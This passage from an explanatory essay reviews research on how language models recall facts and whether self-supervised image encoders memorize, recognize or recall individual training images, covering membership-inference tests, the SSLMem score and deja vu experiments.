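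The 63 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several activation strengths for each entity, up to a factor of 200, and kept the best. They also counted only the first token of an answer. But the difference between the right cell and a wrong one is too large for these choices to explain.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the causal evidence varies across model families. For five of the models, the table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an activation test, in which the researchers could use up to five cells per entity.

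| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also spread over more layers and tended to lie deeper. In OLMo, suppressing a cell damaged recall of the control entity too. A language model can therefore develop a single neuron that gives access to an entity, but language models in general don't recall facts this way.

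Even in Qwen2.5, an entity cell responds to the name whatever the relation, and suppressing it affects many facts at once, so it is not a stored fact. Its role is closer to identifying the cue, and other components must then supply the attribute. In this sense recall includes a kind of recognition. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues also found separate signals for whether the model can recall facts about a name.

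### What makes this cued recall

The answer has to come from the model, not the prompt. In the experiment with X, neither the name nor the answer is in the text, yet activating one neuron often produces facts about the right person. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts that contain a wrong answer, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Averaged over the models, about 30 percent of the answers were the true capital, which the models could not have copied from the prompt because it did not appear there.

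A correct answer could still come from inference rather than recall. Given the standard example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model might get "German" from the sound of the name without having stored anything about Merkel. That would be correlation, like guessing a waterbird from a picture of water. The tracing experiments use prompts that the model answers correctly, and they do not compare it with a reference model that never saw the fact. They are therefore more convincing evidence of recall for arbitrary facts, such as which city has the Space Needle, than for facts one could guess.

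Changing the relation also has to change the answer, because otherwise the model might only be producing a word that goes with the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested the mechanism behind this in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Swapping the relation changed which attention heads at the final position drew on the subject. The researchers picked the 10 percent of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what those heads carried from the subject to the end of the prompt. This changed the model's top answer for 52 to 67 percent of new prompts, compared with 8 to 12 percent when they removed similarly large contributions from random heads. Popovič and Färber also cite earlier work in which researchers isolated the relation's contribution at the final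 token and transplanted it into other prompts.

The third feature is the readout, which training shapes together with the MLPs that supply attributes and the heads that select one. This distinguishes the language model from a pure image encoder, but the difference lies in what training attached to the store. If someone cut GPT-2 off after the subject's vector, the right answer would rank around 1,000th in that vector, and they would need a probe or some other readout to extract it.

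### What is still unclear

Researchers disagree about which weights hold the facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several architectures and found that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but that facts in Qwen-type models are concentrated more in attention. This seems to conflict with the evidence from entity cells, which are MLP neurons and are clearest in a Qwen model. Both results could be right if Qwen's MLPs identify the subject and its attention weights hold more of the attributes, but neither study shows this. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that attention alone can be enough in principle, by mathematically constructing a one-layer model without an MLP that recalls attributes perfectly on artificial data. One head picks out attributes of the right type, and another removes those that don't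 belong to the subject.

How widely a model spreads each fact is also uncertain. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 525 topics from Wikipedia. For each topic, Hong and colleagues switched off the MLP values most associated with it and compared the damage to questions about the topic with the damage to other questions. The damage was more selective in models that knew more, with a correlation of 0.92. They conclude that stronger models store related knowledge in more specialized values. Part of the correlation may come from the multiple-choice format, because a weak model's accuracy starts near the 25 percent expected from guessing and can't fall much further. However, they saw a similar trend with open-ended questions, which don't have that problem.

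The order of the steps is less fixed than the standard account implies. In a prompt such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the right answer depends on the year. When Niwa and colleagues copied the subject's vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while answers for other years hardly changed. The words before the name had therefore already affected the subject's vector, so it is not just a fixed list of everything the model knows about Ronaldo. Information about the year also reached the final position directly, where MLPs in the upper layers used it to favor one club. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive, and the model used both for most prompts.

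Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) pose the most serious challenge to simple accounts of where a model retrieves facts, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer correctly. They let the subject's vector skip as many layers as possible, and fed the skipped layers vectors from a different subject so that those layers could not contribute the fact. On average, the subject's vector was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but several layers had to process it first. In a third of the sets for Llama and more than three quarters for Qwen, these layers were not all consecutive.

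For about four facts in five, Hochman and colleagues found another path that also led to the right answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The final vector was often not enough by itself. When the researchers kept only that vector and replaced the subject's earlier vectors with another subject's, Llama got 44.5 percent of the answers wrong, so the rest of the network evidently uses information from several stages of the subject's processing. They do not know whether a model normally uses the deeper paths or whether these are leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces the information through them.

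## How can one tell that an image encoder has stored a particular image?

The experiments on language models all measure the probability of a word, such as "Seattle". A pure image encoder gives researchers only vectors to compare, and step 2 of the objection assumes that training on an image makes a detectable difference to them. To test that assumption, researchers have to work out what kind of difference to look for, and then separate the effect of one image from the encoder's general skill.

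### Why the training favours memory for single images

SimCLR processes images in batches. From a batch of N images it makes 2N views, two of each. For view i and its partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction), the sum runs over every view except i itself, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is a softmax like the one in a language model, but the options are the other 2N − 1 views instead of tokens, and the right answer is the one from the same photograph. Each image is in effect a class of its own. Researchers call this instance discrimination, and in their paper on localizing memorization Wang and colleagues describe it as what self-supervised learning optimizes for above all.

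Suppose a batch contains two photographs of swans, and the encoder gives all four views the same vector. The partner of view i then ties with both views of the other swan, so the fraction can't exceed one third. A network trained to label photographs could give both swans the same vector, since "swan" is the right label for both. SimCLR keeps adjusting the weights until the two photographs get different vectors. General features, such as the colour of the water or the angle of the neck, may be enough to separate them, and these features also work on new photographs, so the loss does not strictly require memory. But anything that makes the views of one photograph agree with each other and differ from the rest lowers the loss. Training also repeats the same photographs hundreds of times, which gives the weights many chances to adapt to their peculiarities.

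Other methods apply similar pressure in different ways. MoCo compares each view with a long queue of embeddings from earlier batches. DINO, from which DINOv3 descends, pulls an image's views together without pushing other images away. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image, typically 75 percent, and learns to reconstruct it using a temporary decoder. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that this also draws differently masked versions of an image together. The paper calls the closeness of an image's views "alignment" and treats it as the common element of all these methods.

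### Guessing which images were in the training set

If an encoder has stored a training image, it should give different views of that image more similar embeddings than its general skill alone would produce. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, used this for membership inference, which means deciding whether a given item was in a model's training data. They passed ten random views of an image through the encoder and computed the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs of embeddings. A small classifier then took the 45 similarities, sorted by size, and labelled the image "member" or "non-member". To have images of known status for training the classifier, they first trained a "shadow" encoder of their own.

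They tested the method on encoders trained on 10,000 images for 1,600 passes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in ten categories, the classifier was right 91.4 percent of the time when the shadow encoder matched the target in architecture, training method and type of data, and 86.2 percent when it matched in none. Guessing would give 50 percent. A classifier that received only the image's own embedding was right 50.7 percent of the time, so the evidence of membership seemed to lie in the relation between embeddings rather than in any one of them.

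Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, found that a single embedding vector can be enough to tell whether an encoder was trained on an image. They trained encoders with three successive versions of MoCo, each on 20,000 images, and measured the length of each image's embedding, √(v₁² + v₂² + …). They fitted one bell curve to the lengths for known training images and another to the lengths for images not used in training, then assigned each further image to the likelier curve. With the newest MoCo and a ResNet-50, a standard non-transformer network, this method was right 91 to 98 percent of the time on three collections of small images.

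With the oldest version of MoCo, every test tried was close to chance, including that of Liu and colleagues, which had originally reached 91 percent on the same version. The training sets differed in size, but an increase from 10,000 images to 20,000 hardly seems enough to explain a drop to 50 percent. Success at membership inference evidently depends on details of the training that these experiments do not isolate.

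For encoders trained by masking, another signal is the error in reconstructing the hidden parts of an image, which is lower for training images. *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this error to infer whether an image was in the training set. The test requires a decoder, so as it stands it does not apply to an encoder alone.

A test can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable for any one image. When Sun and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 images outside the training set, the best test in their comparison identified fewer than 6 percent of the training images. Combining evidence from many images helps if the question is only whether a company used somebody's collection. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for this that compares a suspect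 encoder with a shadow encoder. But a positive result doesn't show which images in the collection the encoder stored.

An encoder can also give similar embeddings to different views of an image without having stored it. In a close-up of a brick wall, all the crops look much alike, so any competent encoder will embed them similarly whether or not it trained on that photograph. Showing that an encoder has stored the photograph therefore requires knowing how similar the embeddings would be if it hadn't trained on it.

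### Leaving one image out

Vitaly Feldman proposed a definition of memorization in 2020 that makes this comparison for classifiers. Take a set S of labelled images that includes image x with label y. A classifier's memorization of that label is

P(answer y to x after training on S) − P(answer y to x after training on S without x).

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights. Suppose someone labelled a photograph of a swan "teapot". Networks trained on it might answer "teapot" 95 percent of the time, while networks trained without it never would, so the memorization is 0.95. For a typical swan with the right label, both sets of networks answer "swan", so the memorization is about zero even though one set trained on the photograph.

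Self-supervised training has no y. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of the right label with alignment. For an encoder f and an image x, they define

L(f, x) = the average of d(f(x′), f(x″)) over random pairs of views,

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. They measure it on the backbone's output, not the projector's. A good classifier has a high probability of answering y, but good alignment means a low L, so the order of the subtraction has to change:

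m(x) = average L(g, x) − average L(f, x).

Here f denotes encoders trained on S, g denotes encoders trained on S without x, and the averages are taken over repeated training runs. This score is called SSLMem.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Take an odd photograph, a swan on a kitchen floor. Without it in the training set, its views lie 0.9 apart on average. With it, they lie 0.3 apart. The raw score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. In their later paper, where they adapted the score to single layers, Wang and colleagues normalize it by dividing by the sum of the two distances:

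(0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

The brick wall's views are 0.3 apart under both encoders, so its score is zero, even though f aligns them exactly as well as it aligns the swan's. Someone who looked only at f could not tell the two cases apart.

The 2024 paper instead normalizes by dividing each raw score by the range of raw scores in the experiment. If the largest were 0.9 and the smallest −0.6, the swan would get 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. Scores from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale, and in the 2024 paper a single extreme image can shift every other image's score.

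### Scores for real encoders

Applying the definition strictly would require training several encoders for every image of interest. Wang and colleagues instead trained f and g on sets that differed in thousands of images. The table gives the split for CIFAR-10 and the average scores for a small masked autoencoder. The average for the shared group covers a sample of 5,000 images.

| Group | Images | In the training set of | Average score |
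|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 40,000 | f and g | −0.001 |
| Candidate | 5,000 | f only | 0.307 |
| Independent | 5,000 | g only | −0.312 |
| Extra | 5,000 | neither | 0.100 |

Independent images replaced the candidates in g's training set because removing the candidates alone left g with less data and worse alignment in general, which would have inflated the scores. With the replacements, each encoder aligns its own images better, by almost the same amount. This is strong evidence that training has an effect specific to the images in the training set.

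The extra images average clearly above zero in Wang and colleagues' statistical test, at about a third of the candidates' score, although the paper describes their average as close to zero. This is puzzling because neither encoder trained on them, so they should average zero. A general advantage for f could raise their average, but it would also have made the scores of the candidates and independent images less symmetric. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.1 for a single image is not good evidence that the encoder memorized it. Individual scores are also less certain than averages because the training sets of f and g differ in 10,000 images, any of which might affect how the encoders treat x.

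The pattern held for other training methods and datasets. The candidates' average scores were between 0.27 and 0.36 with masked autoencoders, DINO and SimCLR on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), STL-10 and a subset of about 100,000 ImageNet pictures. Memorization also kept rising after the training loss and linear-probe accuracy had levelled off, so it is not just a measure of how good the encoder is.

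Atypical images score highest. Wang and colleagues show this mainly with examples, such as oddly drawn digits and unusual pictures of cars and ships. They explain that a crop of a tyre from an ordinary picture of a car looks like crops from many other pictures, so g learns to align it by training on those, even though this picture was not in its training set. Crops from an odd picture have no close matches in other pictures, so only f, which was trained on that picture, learns to align them well.

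They also compared SSLMem with Feldman's measure on a network trained with labels, where both can be computed. Of the 200 images that scored highest by one measure, 44 percent were also in the top 200 by the other, compared with 4 percent expected by chance. Rankings of the most memorized images were only loosely similar across self-supervised encoders, with a Kendall's tau of 0.21 to 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Either which images are memorized depends heavily on the encoder, or the individual scores are noisy.

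Wang and colleagues claim in the title of their 2024 paper that memorization improves performance on later tasks. For their main evidence, they removed images from a masked autoencoder's ImageNet training data, trained it again, and tested it with linear probes.

| Images removed | ImageNet accuracy | Food-101 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 at random | 66.8% | 56.8% |
| 10,000 most memorized | 64.3% | 55.2% |
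| 20,000 at random | 62.9% | 53.1% |
| 20,000 most memorized | 58.9% | 50.1% |

Food-101 is a separate collection of food photographs, so the loss extends beyond the kind of images the encoder trained on. But removing an image takes away everything the encoder learned from it, including general features unrelated to memory. The most memorized images are also the atypical ones, so a training set without them covers fewer kinds of things. The experiment shows that these images are especially valuable, but not that memorizing them is what helps.

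Wang and colleagues also limited memorization directly by training with differential privacy, a technique that caps each image's influence and adds noise. In their strictest setting, the average score fell from 0.307 to 0.107 and accuracy fell from 69 to 34 percent. But the noise interferes with all learning, so this result is also inconclusive.

### Larger encoders

The encoders in these experiments are tiny by current standards. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), and Siméoni and colleagues trained its successor, DINOv3, on about twelve times as many. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of either model's memory for individual images. The direct evidence for pure encoders is limited to the scale of CIFAR and ImageNet.

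Needing a second encoder is an obstacle because the developer would have to hold back valuable training data and pay for another training run, as Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*. They devised a cheaper variant of Meehan and colleagues' déjà vu test and applied it to published encoders trained on all of ImageNet. These encoders had memorized some images, but fewer than versions of the same encoders trained on 300,000 images.

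Two other tests of larger encoders used poorly chosen non-members. Sun and colleagues found that the official MoCo encoder gave vectors of different lengths to its ImageNet training images and to images from CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide and come from a different collection, so the encoder might have treated them differently even if it had memorized nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and got 66 to 75 percent accuracy. Because OpenAI had not released the training set, they used pictures from Google and Flickr as "potential members" and joined pairs of pictures into single images to ensure they had non-members. Two crops from such a composite can show entirely different photographs, so their embeddings would be less similar under almost any encoder. CLIP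 also learns from captions, so it is an imperfect stand-in for an encoder trained only on images. *Captured by Captions* (2025) extended SSLMem to models like CLIP.

It's hard to predict what a proper test on DINOv3 would find. Liu and colleagues found that membership inference became less accurate as the training set grew, while Wang and colleagues found that larger networks memorized more, with an average score of 0.315 for 11 million weights and 0.350 for 69 million. DINOv3 has both a far larger training set and a far larger network, so the two findings suggest opposite results. It has roughly four weights per training image, whereas the ResNet-50 encoders that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had more than 500. DINOv3 therefore has much less capacity per image on average, but an encoder doesn't have to divide its capacity equally, and it could still strongly memorize a few very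 odd images.

### Who does the recognizing?

In all of these experiments, researchers sort the images into old and new, not the encoder. They make the views, measure the distances and choose a threshold, and for SSLMem they also train a second encoder. A critic could conclude that the encoder only carries a trace of the image, which the researchers detect, and that it recognizes nothing itself.

One can reply that a familiarity signal in any memory, such as the energy of a Hopfield network, needs something to read it. A neuron in a monkey's perirhinal cortex responds weakly to a familiar object, but that response isn't itself a judgment that the object is old, and it is useful only if other parts of the brain act on it. The monkey's brain contains both the memory and the reader, while researchers have to add a reader to the encoder afterwards. But the reader can be very simple. In the experiments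 of Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a threshold on the average similarity of ten views was right 87 percent of the time. The method of Sun and colleagues needs only one number from one vector, once someone has calibrated it on images known to be in the training set. With a few lines of code like these attached, an encoder can tell old images from new ones.

Researchers use the second encoder to rule out that the image would have seemed familiar anyway, not to detect that it is familiar. Psychologists face the same problem with people, who sometimes find a new word familiar. Standing's students saw new pictures among the old ones for a similar reason. The need for a control therefore doesn't show that encoders lack recognition, since tests of people need one too.

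A better reason for caution is that the tests are easy. Liu and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues in their main experiments, drew the non-members from the same varied collection as the members, so a rough signal could separate them, as with Standing's photographs. Nobody tested whether the encoders could distinguish a stored picture of a swan from the same picture with a goose in its place.

The nearest thing to such a test involves models that combine vision and language. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes identifying training images by their robustness to corruption, but reports that this fails when the images outside the training set are ones that DALL-E 2 generated to resemble the training images. Many of the generated images were more robust than the originals, whether or not the originals had been in the training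 set. This may have more to do with generated images than with memory, but it shows that a stable response is weak evidence of memory when the comparison images closely resemble the training images.

So small encoders recognize some of their training images, in the limited sense that a simple reader can tell them from other images. Familiarity requires only a single number, such as the average similarity of the views or the length of a vector. But the change that SSLMem detects could involve more than familiarity. When training pulls a crop of water towards a crop of the swan, the vector for the water may come to carry information about the swan, which a reader given only the water might be able to recover.

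## Can an image encoder supply the missing part of a stored image?

If training leaves an encoder with a lasting link between the water and the swan in one photograph, familiarity can't explain that link. It would also contradict the second part of step 2 of the objection, the claim that encoders cannot supply a missing part when cued with another part.

Meehan and colleagues designed their experiment to look for such links. They call the effect déjà vu memorization and define it much like cued recall. A model shows it when it retains information so specific to one training image that someone can recover aspects of the image from a part that doesn't contain them. The recovered information must also go beyond what correlation would reveal.

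### From a patch of water to a dam

The experiment has five steps.

1. Meehan and colleagues divided ImageNet's training pictures into sets A, B and X. Sets A and B had between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures each, depending on the run, and X had 500,000. In the largest runs A and B shared some pictures, but each picture used in the test was in only one of them.
2. They trained one encoder on A and another on B, in the same way and without labels.
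3. ImageNet marks the object in some of its pictures with a box. For each such picture in A, they cut out the largest rectangle that did not touch a box. This background crop is the cue.
4. They passed the crop through encoder A and found the 100 pictures in X with the closest embeddings. The most common label among those 100 is the answer.
5. They repeated step 4 with encoder B, using the same crop and the same set X.

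Encoder B, the reference model, was not trained on the picture, so when it leads to the right answer, the crop itself must have suggested the object. This happens often. For example, a crop that shows a basketball player suggests a basketball. Encoder B is right far more often than random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

Two pictures of dams show the difference between correlation and memory. In one, the crop shows part of a concrete structure, and both encoders place it near pictures of other dams. In the other, the crop shows only water. Encoder B places that crop near pictures of things often found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, while encoder A places it only near pictures of dams.

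### How much the encoders had stored

Most of the results are for VICReg, a training method that pulls the embeddings of an image's views together but does not push those of different images apart. It avoids giving every image the same embedding by requiring the numbers in the embedding to vary from image to image. Meehan and colleagues ranked the crops by how consistently their 100 neighbours shared a label. For the top 1 percent, the label inferred using encoder A was correct nearly 95 percent of the time.

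Only part of that is memory. To measure that part, they defined a déjà vu score, which is encoder A's accuracy on the 20 percent of crops it was most confident about minus encoder B's accuracy on the 20 percent it was most confident about. They chose 20 percent because the gap was about widest there, at a little over 30 points. The gap at the top 1 percent was therefore probably no larger, so encoder B must have been right on roughly 60 percent or more of the crops in its own top 1 percent.

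The score depended heavily on the length of training. With 300,000 pictures, it rose from under 10 points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000, a number also used in the original VICReg paper. The score hardly changed as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures. A standard measure of overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training pictures and its accuracy on new ones, showed neither pattern. The gap changed by only a few points after the 250th pass, and it shrank by more than half as the training set grew.

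The score compares different crops for the two encoders, so it does not give the number of memorized pictures. To get that number, Meehan and colleagues sorted the pictures by which encoder led to the right label.

| | Encoder B right | Encoder B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder A right** | Correlated | Memorized: over 15% after 1,000 passes |
| **Encoder A wrong** | Misrepresented: under 5% | Unassociated |

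Some pictures land in the "memorized" cell by luck. If neither encoder had any memory for single pictures, A would beat B as often as B beat A, and the "memorized" and "misrepresented" cells would hold the same number of pictures. Subtracting the "misrepresented" share (up to 5 percent) from the "memorized" share (more than 15 percent) therefore corrects for luck, and leaves at least 10 percent of the pictures memorized. This estimate could be too low, since the test can't detect memory for a picture whose object is easy to guess, or memory for anything other than the object's category.

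Some examples suggest that the encoders had stored more than the category. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but when Meehan and colleagues looked at the neighbours of crops from two pictures of European badgers and two of American badgers, the neighbours showed the matching species each time. With aircraft carriers, the neighbours showed the ship from the same side as the hidden original. The labels in X could not have supplied these details. However, with only two species of badger, a few matches could be luck. The researchers also picked the examples by hand from the 40 most confident pictures in each category, and they do not report how often the species or the angle was wrong.

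### Does the labelled set do the recalling?

The word "dam" comes from the labels in X, not from Encoder A, so a defender of the objection can attribute the recall to X or to the people who labelled it.

But X contains no record of what stood next to that patch of water, because the picture isn't in X. Encoder B had the same crop, 500,000 pictures, labels and voting rule, and it led to sea turtles and submarines. Since only the encoder changed, the link between this water and a dam must be in encoder A's weights. The labels then name the place where encoder A puts the crop.

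Encoder A could have stored something quite simple. Both encoders have learned to place dams near each other, including dams they have never seen, such as those in X. To pass the test, encoder A needs only to have stored that this water belongs near the rest of its own picture, because its general knowledge of dams already places the rest of the picture near the dams in X. This is less impressive than storing a description of a dam, but it is still a link between two parts of a picture that the encoder could not have guessed.

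How much freedom to allow the readout is a fair question. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who later adapted the test, give a formal definition that allows too much. They write a picture as z = (v, t), where v is the background and t is the label of the object. An encoder f has memorized z if some predictor h exists for which

h(f, v) = t, although t is not the most likely label given v alone.

Read literally, this definition is met for every black swan on ordinary water by a predictor h that ignores the encoder and always outputs "black swan". The definition must also require that the researchers choose h without using the picture in question and show that h fails with an encoder that never saw the picture. The nearest-neighbour search of Meehan and colleagues meets both requirements.

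X can still test recall, despite the complaint that choosing from 1,000 categories makes it a multiple-choice test. A language model also chooses from a fixed list, its vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens. Lucky guesses are rare with 1,000 options, and the options don't include the stored picture, whereas those in a recognition test would.

The objection still has some force on a different point, because a crop of water doesn't specify which attribute to produce. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the cue specifies the attribute, and a different relation brings out a different answer. With a crop, the experimenter's labels determine which attribute comes out. Meehan and colleagues got the category because X has category labels, and with colour labels they might have read the colour from the same vector. In this respect, the crop's embedding is like the vector that GPT-2 builds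 at the last token of a subject's name, which contains many attributes before the relation has selected one.

Cued recall in psychology doesn't always involve a relation either. Participants in Tulving and Thomson's experiment saw "ground" and had to produce COLD, and the two words only needed to have appeared together. Water and a dam in the same photograph are connected in the same way. So encoder A with a simple readout passes something close to a psychologist's test of cued recall, though not the harder test that a language model passes when it answers different questions about one subject. The claim that encoders only recognize is therefore too strong, at least for encoders like this one.

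### The projector and the training method

The size of the effect depends heavily on which part of the network is tested. Meehan and colleagues took their main measurements at the output of the projector, a small extra network that users normally discard. When they tested VICReg layer by layer, most of the effect was in the projector's last two layers, and it was close to zero in the backbone. This makes sense because the training loss acts directly on the projector's output, pushing it toward the same vector for all crops of a picture. Someone who downloads only a VICReg backbone therefore gets a network that shows almost none of the effect.

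In SimCLR, by contrast, the backbone showed about as much memorization as the projector, which has two layers instead of three. Using only the backbone, Meehan and colleagues again obtained pictures of dams from a patch of water, so cued recall is possible in the part of an encoder that people keep.

The VICReg backbone may show recognition without recall. Wang and colleagues measured an average SSLMem score of 0.311 for VICReg's backbone on ImageNet, and no other method they tried scored higher. A backbone could therefore bring the views of a training picture closer together without linking the picture's background to its object. Déjà vu is a harder test because the background crop and the object share no pixels, while ordinary training views often overlap. However, the two teams trained their encoders separately, and nobody has shown both results in one network.

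At the projector, déjà vu scores ranged from about 8 to 33 points across five self-supervised methods and one network trained with labels. Among the self-supervised methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, a related method, scored highest, while SimCLR and BYOL scored lowest. Only BYOL scored below the network trained with labels. Accuracy on other tasks does not explain these differences, since Barlow Twins and SimCLR did about equally well with linear probes. Larger networks memorized more. VICReg also memorized more with its recommended settings than with more weight on pulling views together, though one might expect the opposite. Meehan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some settings produce so much more déjà vu than others.

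Wang and colleagues object that the test needs labelled pictures similar to the training data and relies on cropping, which some training methods don't use. These are good reasons not to use the test as a general measure of memorization, but they matter less here because the question is whether any pure encoder can link a part to the whole.

### Replacing the second encoder

To test published encoders without training a second one, Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the crop and the neighbour search but replaced encoder B with a model that estimates directly how well a background predicts an object. One version is a ResNet-50 that they trained on labelled background crops. The other lists the things visible in the crop and combines them with a naive Bayes formula:

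P(object | crop) = P(object) × the product of P(thing | object) / P(thing) over the things in the crop.

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a black swan, and water is in the background of 60 percent of those pictures but only 10 percent of all pictures. Water in the background raises the probability of a black swan sixfold, to 0.6 percent. That is still low, so an encoder that correctly infers a black swan from the water in a particular picture has probably used memory.

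For encoders trained on 300,000 pictures, the ResNet version of the test found about as much memorization as the original. Results for single pictures depended much more on the choice of reference model. Two reference models typically agreed on only about 40 percent of pictures, as did reference encoders trained on the same data with different methods. A claim such as "this encoder remembers this dam" is therefore much less certain than a claim about the average over thousands of pictures.

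Among the published encoders, VICReg and Barlow Twins again memorized more than DINO. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the published encoders memorized less than the versions trained on 300,000 pictures because a larger training set made them generalize better. This seems to conflict with Meehan and colleagues' finding that memorization stayed flat between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures. Memorization may decline only with larger sets, or the published encoders may differ in other details of their training.

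### Captions as cues

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extend the test to CLIP-type models. These aren't pure image encoders, because they also have a text encoder and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The cue is the caption of a training picture. They embed the caption, find the closest pictures in a public collection, and list the objects in them. They then count how many of those objects are also in the training picture, and compare the result with that of a second model that never saw the pair.

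A caption rarely mentions everything in a picture. Any competent model could guess apples and carrots from "A table full of fruits and vegetables", but not a particular vase in the corner. If a model trained on the pair retrieves pictures with more of the right objects than a model that wasn't, the extra objects probably come from memory. Because a caption shares no pixels with the picture, this version of the test also avoids a weakness of the original, in which the background crop could contain a faint shadow or reflection of the object.

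With 10 million training pairs, the trained model's list of objects was more precise than the second model's for some pairs and less precise for others. The first group was larger by 9.1 percent of all pairs, a difference that would be zero without memorization. Randomly hiding 30 percent of the caption words during training cut the difference to 3.4 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 25.2 to 24.1 percent. Average memorization fell as the number of training pairs rose from 1 million to 50 million, but even in the model trained on 10 million, a few pairs had a much stronger effect than the rest. For the ten with the strongest effect, the share of correct objects could be more than 30 percentage points higher than with the second model.

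Kokhlikyan and colleagues also made a version of this test that needs only one CLIP-type model, with an ordinary text-embedding model as the reference. They found a gap of about 7 percent for a published model trained on 15 million pairs when they predicted ten objects per picture.

*Captured by Captions* criticizes the caption test for counting only objects and ignoring spatial relationships and visual patterns. It extends SSLMem into CLIPMem, which compares how well a picture matches its caption in models trained with and without the pair. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) lists the caption test and CLIPMem as the only earlier measures for image-text models, and extends the with-and-without comparison to models that also take in audio and video. These with-and-without comparisons need no labels or object detectors, but they test recognition, because they give the model all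 parts of the stored item and measure how well the parts match. The older déjà vu tests remain more informative about cued recall.

### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders seem to offer a more direct case, because they are trained to fill in the hidden patches of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed the encoder to process only the visible patches. A small decoder then receives the encoder's vectors and placeholders marking the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden patches' pixels. Training reduces the average squared error on those patches, and users discard the decoder afterward.

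While the decoder is attached, the network produces content absent from the cue, without labels or a search through other pictures. But most of this content need not come from memory. He et al. demonstrate the method on pictures the network had never seen. With only 39 of 196 patches visible, it often draws the right kind of thing in the right place, and where it departs from the original, the result is still plausible. The network is using correlations between parts of pictures, as a person does when guessing the rest of a face from one eye.

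*SimMIM* (2021), which describes a similar method, gives an example of what correlation can't do. When the mask left less than a tenth of an object visible, the network could still detect the object. When the mask covered the object completely, the network filled the gap with background. These pictures were also new to the network. If a network drew a swan over a completely hidden swan from its training data, and a reference model drew only water, the first network would pass Meehan and colleagues' test without any labels.

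Networks with enough capacity for their training set can recall whole pictures. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, with far more weights than they needed. The training pictures became attractors, so repeatedly feeding the output back in as input led to a stored picture, much as a Hopfield network settles into a stored pattern. *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023) describes a more elaborate method for recovering training pictures from masked versions. The method never accurately recovered a picture from outside the training set, so its successes come from memory. However, these networks include a decoder, and the main experiments trained them until their error was almost zero.

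*A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes the same effect in an image generator. After training on a small part of CIFAR-10, the generator faithfully rebuilt training pictures when 95 percent of each was hidden, but the share of memorized pictures fell as the training set grew.

It is harder to tell how much a masked autoencoder's encoder remembers. When Wang and colleagues ran a déjà vu test on three methods using ImageNet, the masked autoencoder had the highest rate, at 21.3 percent, against 20.6 for VICReg and 20.1 for DINO. But it ranked lowest on SSLMem. Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy masking creates strong links between fragments of background and objects, which the déjà vu test picks up. The differences are small, and their description of the test mentions no reference encoder. Without one, the rates would include correct guesses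 based on general correlations between backgrounds and objects, as well as memory of particular images.

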